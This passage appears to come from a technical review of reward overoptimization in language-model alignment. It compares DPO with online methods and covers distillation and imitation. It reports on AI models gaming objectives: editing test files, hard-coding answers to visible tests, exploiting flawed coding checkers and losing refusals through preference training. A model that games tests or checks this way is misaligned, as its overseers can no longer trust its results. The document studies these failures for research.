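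The example works without contradictory judgments. In a case from Xu, Fu and colleagues' *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), the only judgment is that $y_1$ is better than $y_2$. DPO's loss approaches its minimum as the probability of $y_2$ goes to zero, so probabilities of (0.1, 0, 0.9) for the three answers fit as well as (1, 0, 0). Xu, Fu and colleagues set the reference probability of $y_3$ to zero and argued that PPO, unlike DPO, would keep it there. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) objects that DPO's learning process would also keep it at zero. Real language models give every answer some positive probability, so this dispute matters more for the example than for practice.

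Comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_2$ don't determine a reward model's score for $y_3$ either. Xu and colleagues prove that any policy PPO finds by optimizing a reward model fitted to the dataset also minimizes the DPO loss on that dataset. So if PPO's policy exploits the reward model, that policy is also a DPO solution. DPO training may not reach it, though, because the loss doesn't favour that policy over the harmless solutions.

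They also ran a small test with eight prompts and eight responses. Both DPO and the reward model overrated some responses that the data didn't cover, and DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept such responses rare because its KL penalty applied to the responses it sampled. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* suggests, based on this result, that DPO's trouble may come less from its loss than from the missing regularization.

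Rafailov and colleagues built a toy version of text generation to track how training moves probability between outputs. A small recurrent network made three choices in a row, with three options each time, which gives 27 possible paths. They trained it to imitate three of the paths, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC to a single comparison between two of those. With β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, all three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the comparison, often concentrating it on a few of them. Repeated DPO runs spread the probability differently, as one would expect if many solutions fit equally well.

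They also suggest why a small β makes matters worse. In their interpretation, a DPO-trained model holds an estimate $Q$ of the value of every possible next token. The value of a partly written answer is then

$$V=\beta\log\sum_{\text{tokens}}e^{Q/\beta}$$

The sum covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens that no answer in the dataset uses at that point. As β shrinks, $V$ approaches the largest single estimate, so one overrated token can raise the value of everything leading up to it. The estimates depend on that token even though training never samples it. Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning algorithms guard against this problem, but DPO doesn't.

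### Where the probability goes

The probability of the preferred answers often falls during DPO training. Some of this is unavoidable because developers usually start by training the reference policy to imitate the preferred answers, so moving away from that policy lowers the answers' average log-probability. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates at first improved as these probabilities fell, and declined only when the probabilities fell too far. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reported a steady fall in the combined probability of the preferred and rejected answers and interpreted it as a sign that probability was moving to answers unlike the data. That inference is uncertain because a close paraphrase of a preferred answer could have gained the probability that the original lost.

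In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) looked at which answers became more likely during training. They trained models with DPO on a single prompt whose two answers were one token each. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

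This happens because each possible next token is scored by the inner product of the model's hidden state with a vector for that token. Training on the pair moves the hidden state along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. Suppose, in an invented two-dimensional example, that "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−1.2, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0.2, 1), and a step in that direction raises the score of "Yes" more than the score of "No", in a ratio of 1.2 to 0.8. The subtraction cancels the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share, and most of what remains raises "No" and "Yes" equally.

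The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and had each one write two answers per request. A judge model labelled refusals as better than compliance, and a reward model broke ties. Both answers were refusals for over 70% of the requests, so DPO mostly trained the models to prefer one refusal over another. Training cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, even though no label favoured complying over refusing.

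They then scored each pair by the similarity of the model's internal representations of the two answers. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the most distinct answers prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding an imitation term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less.

### Length and formatting

People who compare answers often favour the longer one, and DPO exaggerates that preference. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that DPO significantly exploits length on two human-feedback datasets, across a range of training settings. Adding a length penalty to the loss improved length-corrected win rates by up to 15–20%. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) traces part of the problem to DPO's loss. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a longer answer has more terms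 through which training can change the loss. The paper's modified loss shortened outputs by 10–40% while improving performance.

Correcting for length doesn't eliminate overoptimization. When Rafailov and colleagues applied the length penalty to the 2.8-billion Pythia model, win rates still rose and then fell, and at low KL the penalized model did worse than the ordinary one. They also found that models with a tight KL budget relied more on length than models with a loose one. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity or a tight KL budget relies on the simplest feature of the data.

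The choice of judge complicates all of these results. On a dialogue dataset, Nguyen and colleagues found that length-penalized DPO beat ordinary DPO when a reward model judged the answers (83.9% against 81.8%) but lost when GPT-4 did (58.0% against 71.1%). At least one of the two judges is responding to something other than quality. The GPT-4 win rates in the Pythia experiments could have a similar bias.

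Length is the easiest of these features to measure, but DPO can also pick up a reward model's bias toward certain formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) planted such a bias in reward models by adding about 1.4% of extra training data in which bold text or lists marked the better answer. The fine-tuned model wrote five answers to each prompt, the biased reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained on those pairs. The resulting models used more bold text and lists than the starting model, matching the reward model's bias. DPO did no sampling during training, so the bias reached the policy through the stored labels.

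### Errors that arise by chance

A dataset can mislead training even if the judges have no bias. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer whose reward is one point higher than another's loses 27% of their comparisons. This noise averages out over many comparisons of the same two answers, but a single comparison can favor the worse one. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) calls the resulting failures reward hacking and divides them into two types.

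In Type I, a poor answer looks good. Suppose a dataset compares a good answer A with a mediocre answer B 1,000 times, and with a poor answer C once. If that one judgment happens to favour C, more comparisons between A and B won't correct the error, and the DPO loss keeps falling as C's probability rises relative to A's. In Type II, a good answer looks bad. This happens when the initial model already favours an excellent answer that appears only once in the dataset, and training on an unlucky judgment makes the model avoid it.

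Rashidinejad and Tian prove that for a dataset of any size there are three-answer problems on which DPO and IPO fail in these ways, whatever the value of β. With true rewards between 0 and 1, the Type I failure causes a loss of more than 0.15 in expected reward with a probability of at least about 10%. In the Type II problem, the initial model is already the best available, and training lowers its expected reward by more than 0.1 with at least the same probability. For IPO, the Type II result holds when the regularization coefficient is at most 1. Keeping the model close to the reference policy protects poorly against these failures, because a KL penalty does not depend on how many comparisons support each answer.

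Their remedy has two parts. The first, POWER, trains the policy against the least favourable reward function that still fits the comparisons, so an answer with little support gains little. The resulting policy is guaranteed to be nearly as good as the best policy the data cover well. POWER solves their Type I problem but not the Type II one, where it still loses more than 0.2 when used alone. The second part, dynamic labels, gradually replaces recorded judgments with the model's current preferences. For rarely compared pairs, this happens before training has changed the model much, so the model stays close to where it began.

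They tested both on Llama-3-8B models. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses an AI judge.

| Comparisons used for training | DPO | POWER | POWER with dynamic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing answers | 18.5% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| HelpSteer2, answers from the starting model | 40.9% | 43.5% | 47.2% |
| UltraFeedback, existing answers | 22.5% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
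| UltraFeedback, answers from the starting model | 44.2% | 46.9% | 49.0% |

The largest gain over DPO, 13 points, came with the smaller dataset and answers that the starting model had not written. The same setting also gave the largest gain on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, at 11.5 points. These are gains in general quality, and may come only partly from less reward hacking. Rashidinejad and Tian also designed POWER to learn more from well-supported answers far from the reference policy, and they credit part of the improvement to that.

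Their theory assumes that judgments are noisy but follow the true reward on average. A systematic preference for long answers breaks this assumption, and training on more comparisons would only reinforce that preference in the model. They leave the interaction between chance errors and this kind of misspecification to future work.

### Remedies that keep training offline

Nguyen and colleagues start from a different weakness. Near the beginning of training, DPO's loss contains a squared term that works like a KL penalty, but it continues to do so only if the answers come from the current policy. Stored answers come from the reference policy, so the restraint weakens as the model moves away. Their method multiplies the loss on each pair by an importance weight:

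$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The method caps the weight because a few huge values could otherwise dominate training. If training has cut the probability of each answer to a tenth of what it was, the weight is 0.01 and the pair has almost no further effect. The method doesn't measure what the model does outside the data, but its updates shrink toward zero once the data no longer resemble the model's own answers. On the summarization task, runs with a loose constraint settled at a KL divergence of about 30 nats and their performance didn't decline afterwards, so no one had to choose a stopping point.

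On the dialogue dataset, importance weighting won 74.0% of GPT-4's comparisons with the dataset's preferred answers, while DPO won 71.1%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, importance weighting scored 6.3% and DPO scored 5.8%, but χPO, a variant of DPO with a stronger penalty on large probability ratios, scored 6.9%. χPO was also the only earlier method that avoided overoptimization on the summarization task under the loosest constraint.

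Other remedies change the labels or the penalty. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) trains a separate preference model and gives its estimated probabilities to the policy instead of yes-or-no labels. A probability below 100% gives DPO a finite target. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) adjust β for each pair and report better chatbot scores than most DPO variants. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) addresses unrated responses directly by adding a penalty based on the response the reference model gives when it always picks its most likely next token. This brings one more response per prompt into the loss but leaves all the other unrated responses unconstrained.

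Small differences between such methods deserve caution. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) reports the highest length-controlled win rates among the DPO variants it compares. One of its baselines, a pessimistic form of DPO, scored 5.5% with clean data and 5.9% with a quarter of it corrupted. Corruption should not raise the win rate, so gaps of half a point may be noise.

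### Overfitting or gaming?

Ordinary overfitting, in which a model gets better on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same kind, explains some of these results better than others. It fits the chance errors in rarely compared pairs well, but the other results less so. Many of the Pythia runs peaked before preference training had used any comparison twice. The refusal rates of Razin and colleagues' models collapsed on the training requests themselves, where I would expect them to hold up if overfitting were the whole explanation.

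In both cases, the training loss fell, and so did the quality the designers wanted. Overoptimization in reinforcement learning has the same pattern.

Offline training doesn't score the model's own outputs, so it lacks the feedback that would teach the model to exploit a flaw in the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) places reward hacking in the step after a reward model has been fitted, when optimization moves the policy toward outputs on which the reward model is unreliable. DPO has no such step. In the three-response example, training may still move probability to $y_3$, but doing so doesn't improve the loss at all. An online method would sample $y_3$ and, if the reward model overrated it, reinforce it.

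Checking whether the model's outputs have a high implicit reward can't settle the question either. The implicit reward is β times the change in an answer's log-probability, so any answer that training has made more likely has a high implicit reward by definition.

Length and formatting come closest to specification gaming, because the judges rewarded them and a model that pads its answers meets the judges' standard but not the designers'. However, the exploit was already in the dataset, and offline training doesn't test whether even longer answers would score higher. The lost refusals are a different kind of failure, because the labels didn't reward complying with unsafe requests.

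## Given the same data, does sampling from the model make gaming worse?

In most head-to-head comparisons, a model trained on its own samples scores better on the true objective than one trained offline on the same preference data, although both overoptimize. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) varied only the source of the answers, which isn't possible when comparing PPO with DPO. Its main experiments used the IPO loss for both online and offline training. The offline runs took pairs of answers from a stored dataset, while in the online runs a proxy preference model chose between two answers from the current policy.

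A "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters stood in for human judges. It relabelled the stored pairs. The offline runs learned directly from these labels, while the online runs used them to train the proxy. The proxy and the policies had 770 million parameters each. The golden model then compared each trained policy's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed, strong policy.

On all four datasets (summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot conversations), win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, with both online and offline training. Online training generally had the higher win rate at equal KL. Its peak win rate was also higher on every dataset, especially summarization and helpfulness. If anything, the tuning favoured offline training, because its results came from a range of learning rates, regularization strengths and training lengths, while the online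 runs used a single setting.

KL is a poor measure for comparing methods, as Gao and colleagues had warned, but online training's higher peaks don't depend on it. Those peaks don't show that online training gamed the proxy less, however. The proxy became less accurate on the policy's samples as online training went on, and Tang and colleagues think this partly explains the eventual decline. Sampling led the policy to answers that the proxy scored wrongly, but it produced larger gains first.

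### Why fresh answers helped

Tang and colleagues tested five explanations for the gap. One was coverage: an online run sees a wider variety of answers than a stored dataset contains. They saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained a new model on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, and light shuffling did no harm. After a thorough shuffle, the model did little better than one trained on the ordinary dataset, except on the chatbot data. Coverage alone therefore can't explain the gap with the IPO loss, and the timing of the answers seems to matter. The shuffled dataset also contained any exploit the online run had found and the proxy's label for it, so a fixed dataset can preserve the results of an earlier search.

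Better answers in the dataset didn't close the gap either. When both answers in each pair came from a fully trained online policy, offline training improved only slightly on the starting model.

The proxy was better than the policies at telling good answers from bad, which was a third possible explanation, but a policy's accuracy at this task had little relation to its win rate. Offline policies ranked 60–70% of the stored pairs correctly and online policies just under half, yet the online policies wrote better answers.

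The fourth explanation was that the gap came from the loss, which only compares the two answers in a pair. Tang and colleagues instead trained the policy to imitate the winning answer, and online training still did better on two of three datasets. But the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training with this loss, so coverage explains more of the gap in this case. Finally, larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly.

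Data close to the starting policy did help offline training. Pairing answers from the starting policy with answers from step 800 of online training worked much better than pairing answers from steps 800 and 4,000. Such data give offline training roughly what the first stage of an online run would provide, but they match the policy less closely as it changes. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains research agents offline to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning, builds its dataset similarly. The fine-tuned model attempts each task several times, and DPO then trains it on pairs of its best and worst attempts.

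### How often the answers need refreshing

A newer study, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), directly varied the freshness of the data. It trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on answers from a copy of the model, and updated the copy after every training step, every few steps or never. It also ran GRPO fully online. An automatic check compared final answers in mathematics with a reference, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters scored answers to general instructions.

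The table shows accuracy on Math500, a set of competition problems, and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4 as the judge. A dash marks a setting the study didn't report for that task.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, answers never refreshed | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9% | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
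| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | – | 78.7% |
| DPO, refreshed every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

The offline run did much worse even though it trained on answers from its own starting model. In mathematics, a refresh every 100 steps was enough to match fully online training. The choice of loss mattered less than how fresh the data was. *Humanline* (2025) describes a similar pattern in earlier work, where PPO on static data performed like offline DPO, and online DPO closed much of the gap with ordinary PPO.

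These scores measure quality, and the study's design removed some opportunities for gaming. Lanchantin and colleagues excluded multiple-choice mathematics problems because a model can earn the reward by guessing. For general instructions, they kept the checkpoint with the highest reward after correcting for length, which guards against the well-known exploit of padding answers. The size of the gap also depends on the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, offline DPO won 38.3% and fully online DPO 60.1%, a gap of 22 points instead of 30.

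### A student that copies its teacher's errors

Fresh data can also prevent a kind of gaming that involves no reward model. In distillation, a smaller student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. The teacher imperfectly copies the behaviour the designers want, so it is a proxy for that behaviour. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) made the true objective measurable by adding a third model, the oracle, whose answers counted as correct by definition.

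The oracle had 3 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the teacher had 800 million and the student 250 million. Both began by imitating a small set of the oracle's answers, and the student then learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. On held-out prompts, the researchers measured the student's distance from the teacher (the proxy objective) and from the oracle (the true objective). They call it teacher hacking when the student keeps getting closer to the teacher but moves away from the oracle.

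This happened on a news-summarization task when the student made 50 passes over 200,000 prompts with one stored teacher answer each. It didn't happen when the teacher wrote new answers for every pass, or when the student wrote them and the teacher supplied the probabilities. Avoiding the problem therefore doesn't require sampling from the student during training.

The difference came from the variety of the data. Over 50 passes, the offline run repeated the same 200,000 answers, while the online runs used 10 million separately generated ones. Tiapkin and colleagues then kept the number of stored answers fixed but drew them from half or a fifth as many prompts. The training loss and the distance from the teacher hardly changed, but the student ended up further from the oracle. Storing two or three answers per prompt brought the student closer to both the teacher and the oracle. A likely reason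 is that repeating an answer reinforces its quirks, while varied answers average the quirks out and leave the general behaviour that the teacher learned from the oracle.

The experiment shows that fresh data can be safer than repeated data, but it is limited evidence about search for two reasons. First, it doesn't test repeated selection for a high score, because the student never received a reward for finding an unusual answer. If it happened to sample one, training moved its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's, so the answer became more common only if the teacher favoured it. Second, the true objective stayed stable over the first one to three passes, and the problem took many passes to appear, unlike the early decline of DPO on Pythia.

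### What the dataset has to cover

Theory gives one reason for the advantage of online preference training. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare how well the data must cover the possible answers under each method. Their measure of coverage is the largest factor by which a policy can raise an answer's probability above the reference policy's:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

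DPO needs this bound to hold for every possible policy, while online reinforcement learning needs it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. If the learned reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's answers, each method falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Online training's $C$ is never larger than DPO's and can be much smaller.

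DPO needs more because small errors on the covered answers can shift probability to uncovered ones. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers 50% each and never gives a third. Both answers have a true reward of 0, and β = 1. If DPO's implicit reward is too low by just 0.1 on both, the probability of each falls to $0.5\,e^{-0.1}$, or 45.2%, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer, which makes the KL divergence from the reference policy infinite. An online method samples the third answer, and the KL penalty pushes its probability back down.

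The online guarantee also requires a reward model with bounded scores. If all scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $2R/\beta$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that limit is 20 nats. This is loose enough to allow a policy that always edits the test file, which is only 13.8 nats from a reference policy that does so once in a million attempts. For this flaw, online training therefore needs the same $C$ as DPO, one million. If the reward model misjudges only the edit, and by one point, then $\sqrt{\varepsilon}=0.001$ and the bound on the shortfall is about 1,000 points, which is too large to guarantee anything. Song and colleagues note that a bounded KL divergence can still allow errors to grow exponentially.

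HyPO samples from the policy without searching for high scores. It trains on stored pairs with the DPO loss and draws new answers only to estimate and penalize KL divergence. No one labels or scores these answers, so sampling them can't reward an exploit. On a summarization task with Pythia 2.8B, HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, while DPO won 44.4%. HyPO's KL divergence was also lower, at 49 nats compared with 69 for DPO. It still did worse than PPO. Part of the advantage of online methods may therefore come from using samples to limit KL divergence, and the rest from the learned reward.

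### Equal optima, unequal results

A simple argument suggests that sampling from the model should have no advantage over fitting the policy directly to the stored comparisons. The reward model learns only from those comparisons, so its labels on new samples can't add information about what people prefer. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) turns this argument into a theorem. A policy's log-probabilities define a reward, and the policy is optimal for that reward if the objective also includes a bonus for randomness. Fitting a policy to the comparisons therefore selects the same reward as fitting a reward model, and reinforcement learning only turns that reward back into the same policy.

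The proof assumes that optimization is exact and that reward models and policies can represent the same set of rewards. A version with a reference policy also assumes that the network can represent the best-fitting policy. Under these assumptions, the result holds however poor the coverage is. The coverage theory gives a different result because Song and colleagues bound the reward model's scores but leave DPO's implicit reward unbounded, so their two methods choose from different sets of rewards.

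In practice, the gap between online and offline training remained. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on summarization, using DPO's loss for both methods. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and a reward model trained on the original comparisons picked the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, online training raised win rates by 10–12 points, and this lead stayed roughly constant as the amount of preference data changed. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training added almost nothing, which counts against the idea that extra samples just make the optimization easier.

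Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn a simple scoring rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rules. An offline method has to learn the more complicated writing behaviour directly. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose among its summaries about as well as reward models as large as the policy, which supports this explanation.

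The explanation also predicts that the advantage should disappear when writing is little harder than judging. Two-word summaries are such a case, and online training gained only about one point on them. In another test, online training gained nothing when a summary's score was the number of words it shared, in order, with a human-written one. Judging by that score requires knowing the human summary for each prompt, and anyone who knew it could copy it.

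A preference for simple rules doesn't protect against gaming, because "longer is better" is a simple rule. If that rule fits the comparisons well, a reward model can learn it easily and online training can then optimize it efficiently. Under the theorem, both methods favour whatever the best-fitting reward overrates. These experiments used only one or two rounds of sampling, so they barely test the compounding that can make a rare exploit common.

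### When online training does worse

Online training can lose its advantage if it continues for too long against a weak scorer. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that DPO beat PPO in 62% of comparisons. They trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, against proxy reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and measured the true objective with a gold model of 8 billion. Under PPO, the proxy score rose while the gold score eventually fell. This PPO had no KL penalty, so the result doesn't show that DPO would beat a penalized run or one stopped when its gold score peaked.

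The failure coincided with a change in PPO's answers. As training went on, more of them contained tokens that were very unlikely given the reward model's training data. In one set of runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons without such tokens but only 58% of comparisons with them.

Dai and colleagues used this finding to design a different online method, BSPO. Its reward model also predicts the next token in its own training data. If a token has a predicted probability below one in 10,000, BSPO treats it as leading to the worst possible outcome. Offline reinforcement learning uses the same kind of pessimism, but BSPO's policy still samples at every update. BSPO's gold score kept rising, and DPO won only 26% of comparisons against it. Online sampling produced both the worst and the best of the three models, depending on whether training kept the policy to outputs that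 the reward model could score reliably.

In a further test, GPT-4o replaced the gold model. PPO won 50.8% of comparisons with the starting model after 79 steps but only 46.8% after 158. BSPO's win rate rose from 57.5% to 61.5% over the same period. The result of comparing online and offline training can therefore depend on when training stops, even if the data and the starting model stay the same.

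### What average win rates miss

Nearly all of these comparisons use averages, which a rare exploit hardly changes. Suppose online training makes a model do something seriously harmful in one answer out of 1,000. A test with 2,048 prompts, the number Tang and colleagues used, would produce about two such answers. Even if both turned a win into a loss, the win rate would fall by only 0.1 percentage points, while its standard error is about 1.1 points. The test would also have a 13% chance of producing no harmful answers. With 256 prompts, as in the Pythia experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, that chance is 77%.

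A win rate also ignores severity, because a catastrophic answer and a slightly clumsy one each count as one loss. Suppose online training raises the win rate from 50% to 55% but makes 0.5% of answers catastrophic. Over 1,000 answers, the model avoids 50 ordinary losses but gives 5 catastrophic answers. If a catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary loss, those 5 answers are as bad as 5,000 losses, so the model with the higher win rate is much worse to deploy.

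Some exploits may even raise the win rate. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the proxy learned from the golden model's labels, so the two may share mistakes, and an answer that exploits a shared mistake counts as a win. If the stored data don't contain such answers, online training is more likely than offline training to find and reinforce them.

The averages therefore don't rule out that sampling improves typical answers while making rare exploits more common. Researchers could test this by training the same starting model both ways on the same comparisons and counting a known exploit with an exact check, as the impossible coding tasks do. They would need about 23,500 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from 0.2% at the 5% significance level. That is more than 11 times as many as Tang and colleagues used for each policy.

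## Can a model learn to game an objective from examples alone?

A model can learn an exploit from its training examples without discovering it through its own search. Another model or a person produces outputs, a filter keeps those that score well on the proxy, and the new model is trained to imitate them. The search still happens, but in a different system and before the new model is trained.

### Selection in the data

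Suppose a source model works on bugs that are hard for it. It fixes the bug in 0.4% of attempts and edits the test file in 0.1%. A developer keeps the attempts that pass the tests, which are 0.5% of the total, so a fifth of the resulting dataset consists of edits. Let $\mu(y\mid x)$ be the source's probability of writing output $y$, and let $R$ be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The kept examples then follow the distribution

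$$\mu^+(y\mid x)=\frac{\mu(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)}{\Pr(\text{pass}\mid x)}$$

The filter makes every passing output 200 times as common as before, the most that a quantilizer with $q=0.005$ would allow. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives the same formula for graded rewards, with each output weighted by its score. It notes that STaR and ReST, which train a model on its own filtered answers, follow this pattern.

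Imitating filtered data also optimizes the filter's score. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe such imitation as maximizing a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. The bound follows from the inequality $z\ge 1+\log z$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{\pi}{\mu}R\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[R\log\pi\right]+\text{constant}$$

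Supervised fine-tuning on the kept examples maximizes the term with $\log\pi$. If the filter accepts edited tests, raising this term makes edited tests more likely.

A student that would almost never edit a test file on its own gets little protection from that habit, because one in five examples in this dataset contains such an edit. Offline training does limit how far the flaw can spread. A student that imitates the data perfectly will edit the file in 20% of its answers to such bugs, and no later round of selection raises that rate.

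### A few hundred demonstrations

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, tried both reinforcement learning and imitation. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker tests whether a passing solution really works. Some exploits are as simple as inserting a particular string in a comment. The problem descriptions contain hints that look like specifications or error messages, and a model could work out the flaw from them.

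EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters using reinforcement learning, and varied the settings, the mix of exploits and the number of attempts. The models hacked very little unless prompted to. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure checkers' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Some of that gap came from buggy code that the flawed checker accepted but that wasn't an attempt to hack it.

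The group then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13 types. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited the checker in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in under 5%. The same examples therefore taught both models to find new types of exploit, but Qwen mostly used them only on request.

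This doesn't show that imitation induces more hacking than reinforcement learning in general. The fine-tuned models saw working exploits, whereas the models trained with reinforcement learning had to discover them. The comparison also used different models, and EleutherAI had not yet trained GPT-OSS with reinforcement learning. Qwen's weak response to both methods suggests that the starting model matters a lot. In a later experiment, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on exploits for longer, without rewarding the model's own outputs, and its exploit rate on types missing from the training examples rose from 0.03% to 61%.

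The prompt attached to an example also affects what a model learns from it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that all hard-coded the answer to the visible test, and the model learned to do the same on new problems. When they added an instruction to each training prompt, such as a request for code that works only on the given test, the resulting model hacked less under ordinary prompts. Two of the four instructions they tried even left the model better than it had been before training. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the difference between training and test prompts can't alone explain the result.

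A plausible reason is that a model trained on hard-coded answers to ordinary requests learns to answer ordinary requests that way. If the prompts include an instruction to hard-code, the model can fit the same examples by following the instruction. The method is sensitive to wording, though. In a test on flattery, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one instruction much less effective.

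### Hacking despite perfect labels

Removing the hacks from a dataset may not remove the tendency to hack. In 2025, some of the researchers who later developed a method called recontextualization tried to produce a reward hacker by training a model only on honest solutions. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with several visible tests, one of which was wrong. In a system prompt, they instructed it to pass the tests even if that meant writing a special case for the wrong one. With this prompt, 28% of its solutions were hacks.

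The researchers drew ten solutions per problem and used a language model to select honest ones and filter out any remaining hacks. They also checked the data by hand and removed two or three special-cased solutions that the model had missed, which left 146 examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the system prompt that had encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same kind, GPT-4o-mini hacked significantly more often than before training.

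In a control run, the researchers trained on the same solutions but kept the system prompt, and hacking fell. The increase therefore depended on moving the honest answers to a more innocent prompt, not just on the answers themselves. The retrained model also hacked nearly as often as one trained entirely on hacks, but this comparison overstates the effect because the second model was trained with a prompt that asked for hacks. Wichers and colleagues found that such a prompt reduces how much a model learns to hack.

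The labels were perfect only for the final answers, because the filter ignored the model's reasoning, which was also included in each example. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. In some, the model considered a special case before settling on a correct solution. Training without the system prompt taught the model to reason this way in response to an ordinary request.

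A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could increase hacking. Suppose a model focuses on the tests in 10% of its reasoning, and hacks in 40% of those cases but only 2% of the others. Its overall hacking rate is 5.8%. Training on honest examples lowers the hacking rate in test-focused cases to 30% but raises the share of those cases to 32%, so the overall rate rises to 11%, even though every example ended honestly. If the model had focused on the tests in 60% of cases to begin with, the same training would have lowered its overall rate from 24.8% to 11%.

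A similar reversal occurred when the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates. In every model, removing the system prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

It is still uncertain how much of the effect comes from openly suspicious reasoning. In a random sample of ten examples, two were clearly suspicious, one was borderline and seven looked innocent. Critics proposed training on the answers without the reasoning, and some expected the increase to vanish. The researchers agreed that this test would be informative but had not run it. Another objection was that filtering might have favoured problems where hacking is unnatural. Drawing ten solutions per problem reduces this risk, because even a problem that is usually hacked can then contribute an honest solution.

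Filtering out suspicious words might not be enough either. In its later fine-tuning experiment, EleutherAI searched the reasoning before successful exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such word in 62.5% of 56 exploits at an early checkpoint, but in only 16.7% of 192 exploits later in training. The early exploits looked accidental, as if ordinary reasoning had led to code that exploited the checker.

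A model might also learn from a signal in the examples that no reader could find. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and had it solve grade-school mathematics problems. They removed wrong answers and any sign of misalignment, then fine-tuned a fresh copy on the rest. About 8% of this copy's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, compared with under 1% for controls.

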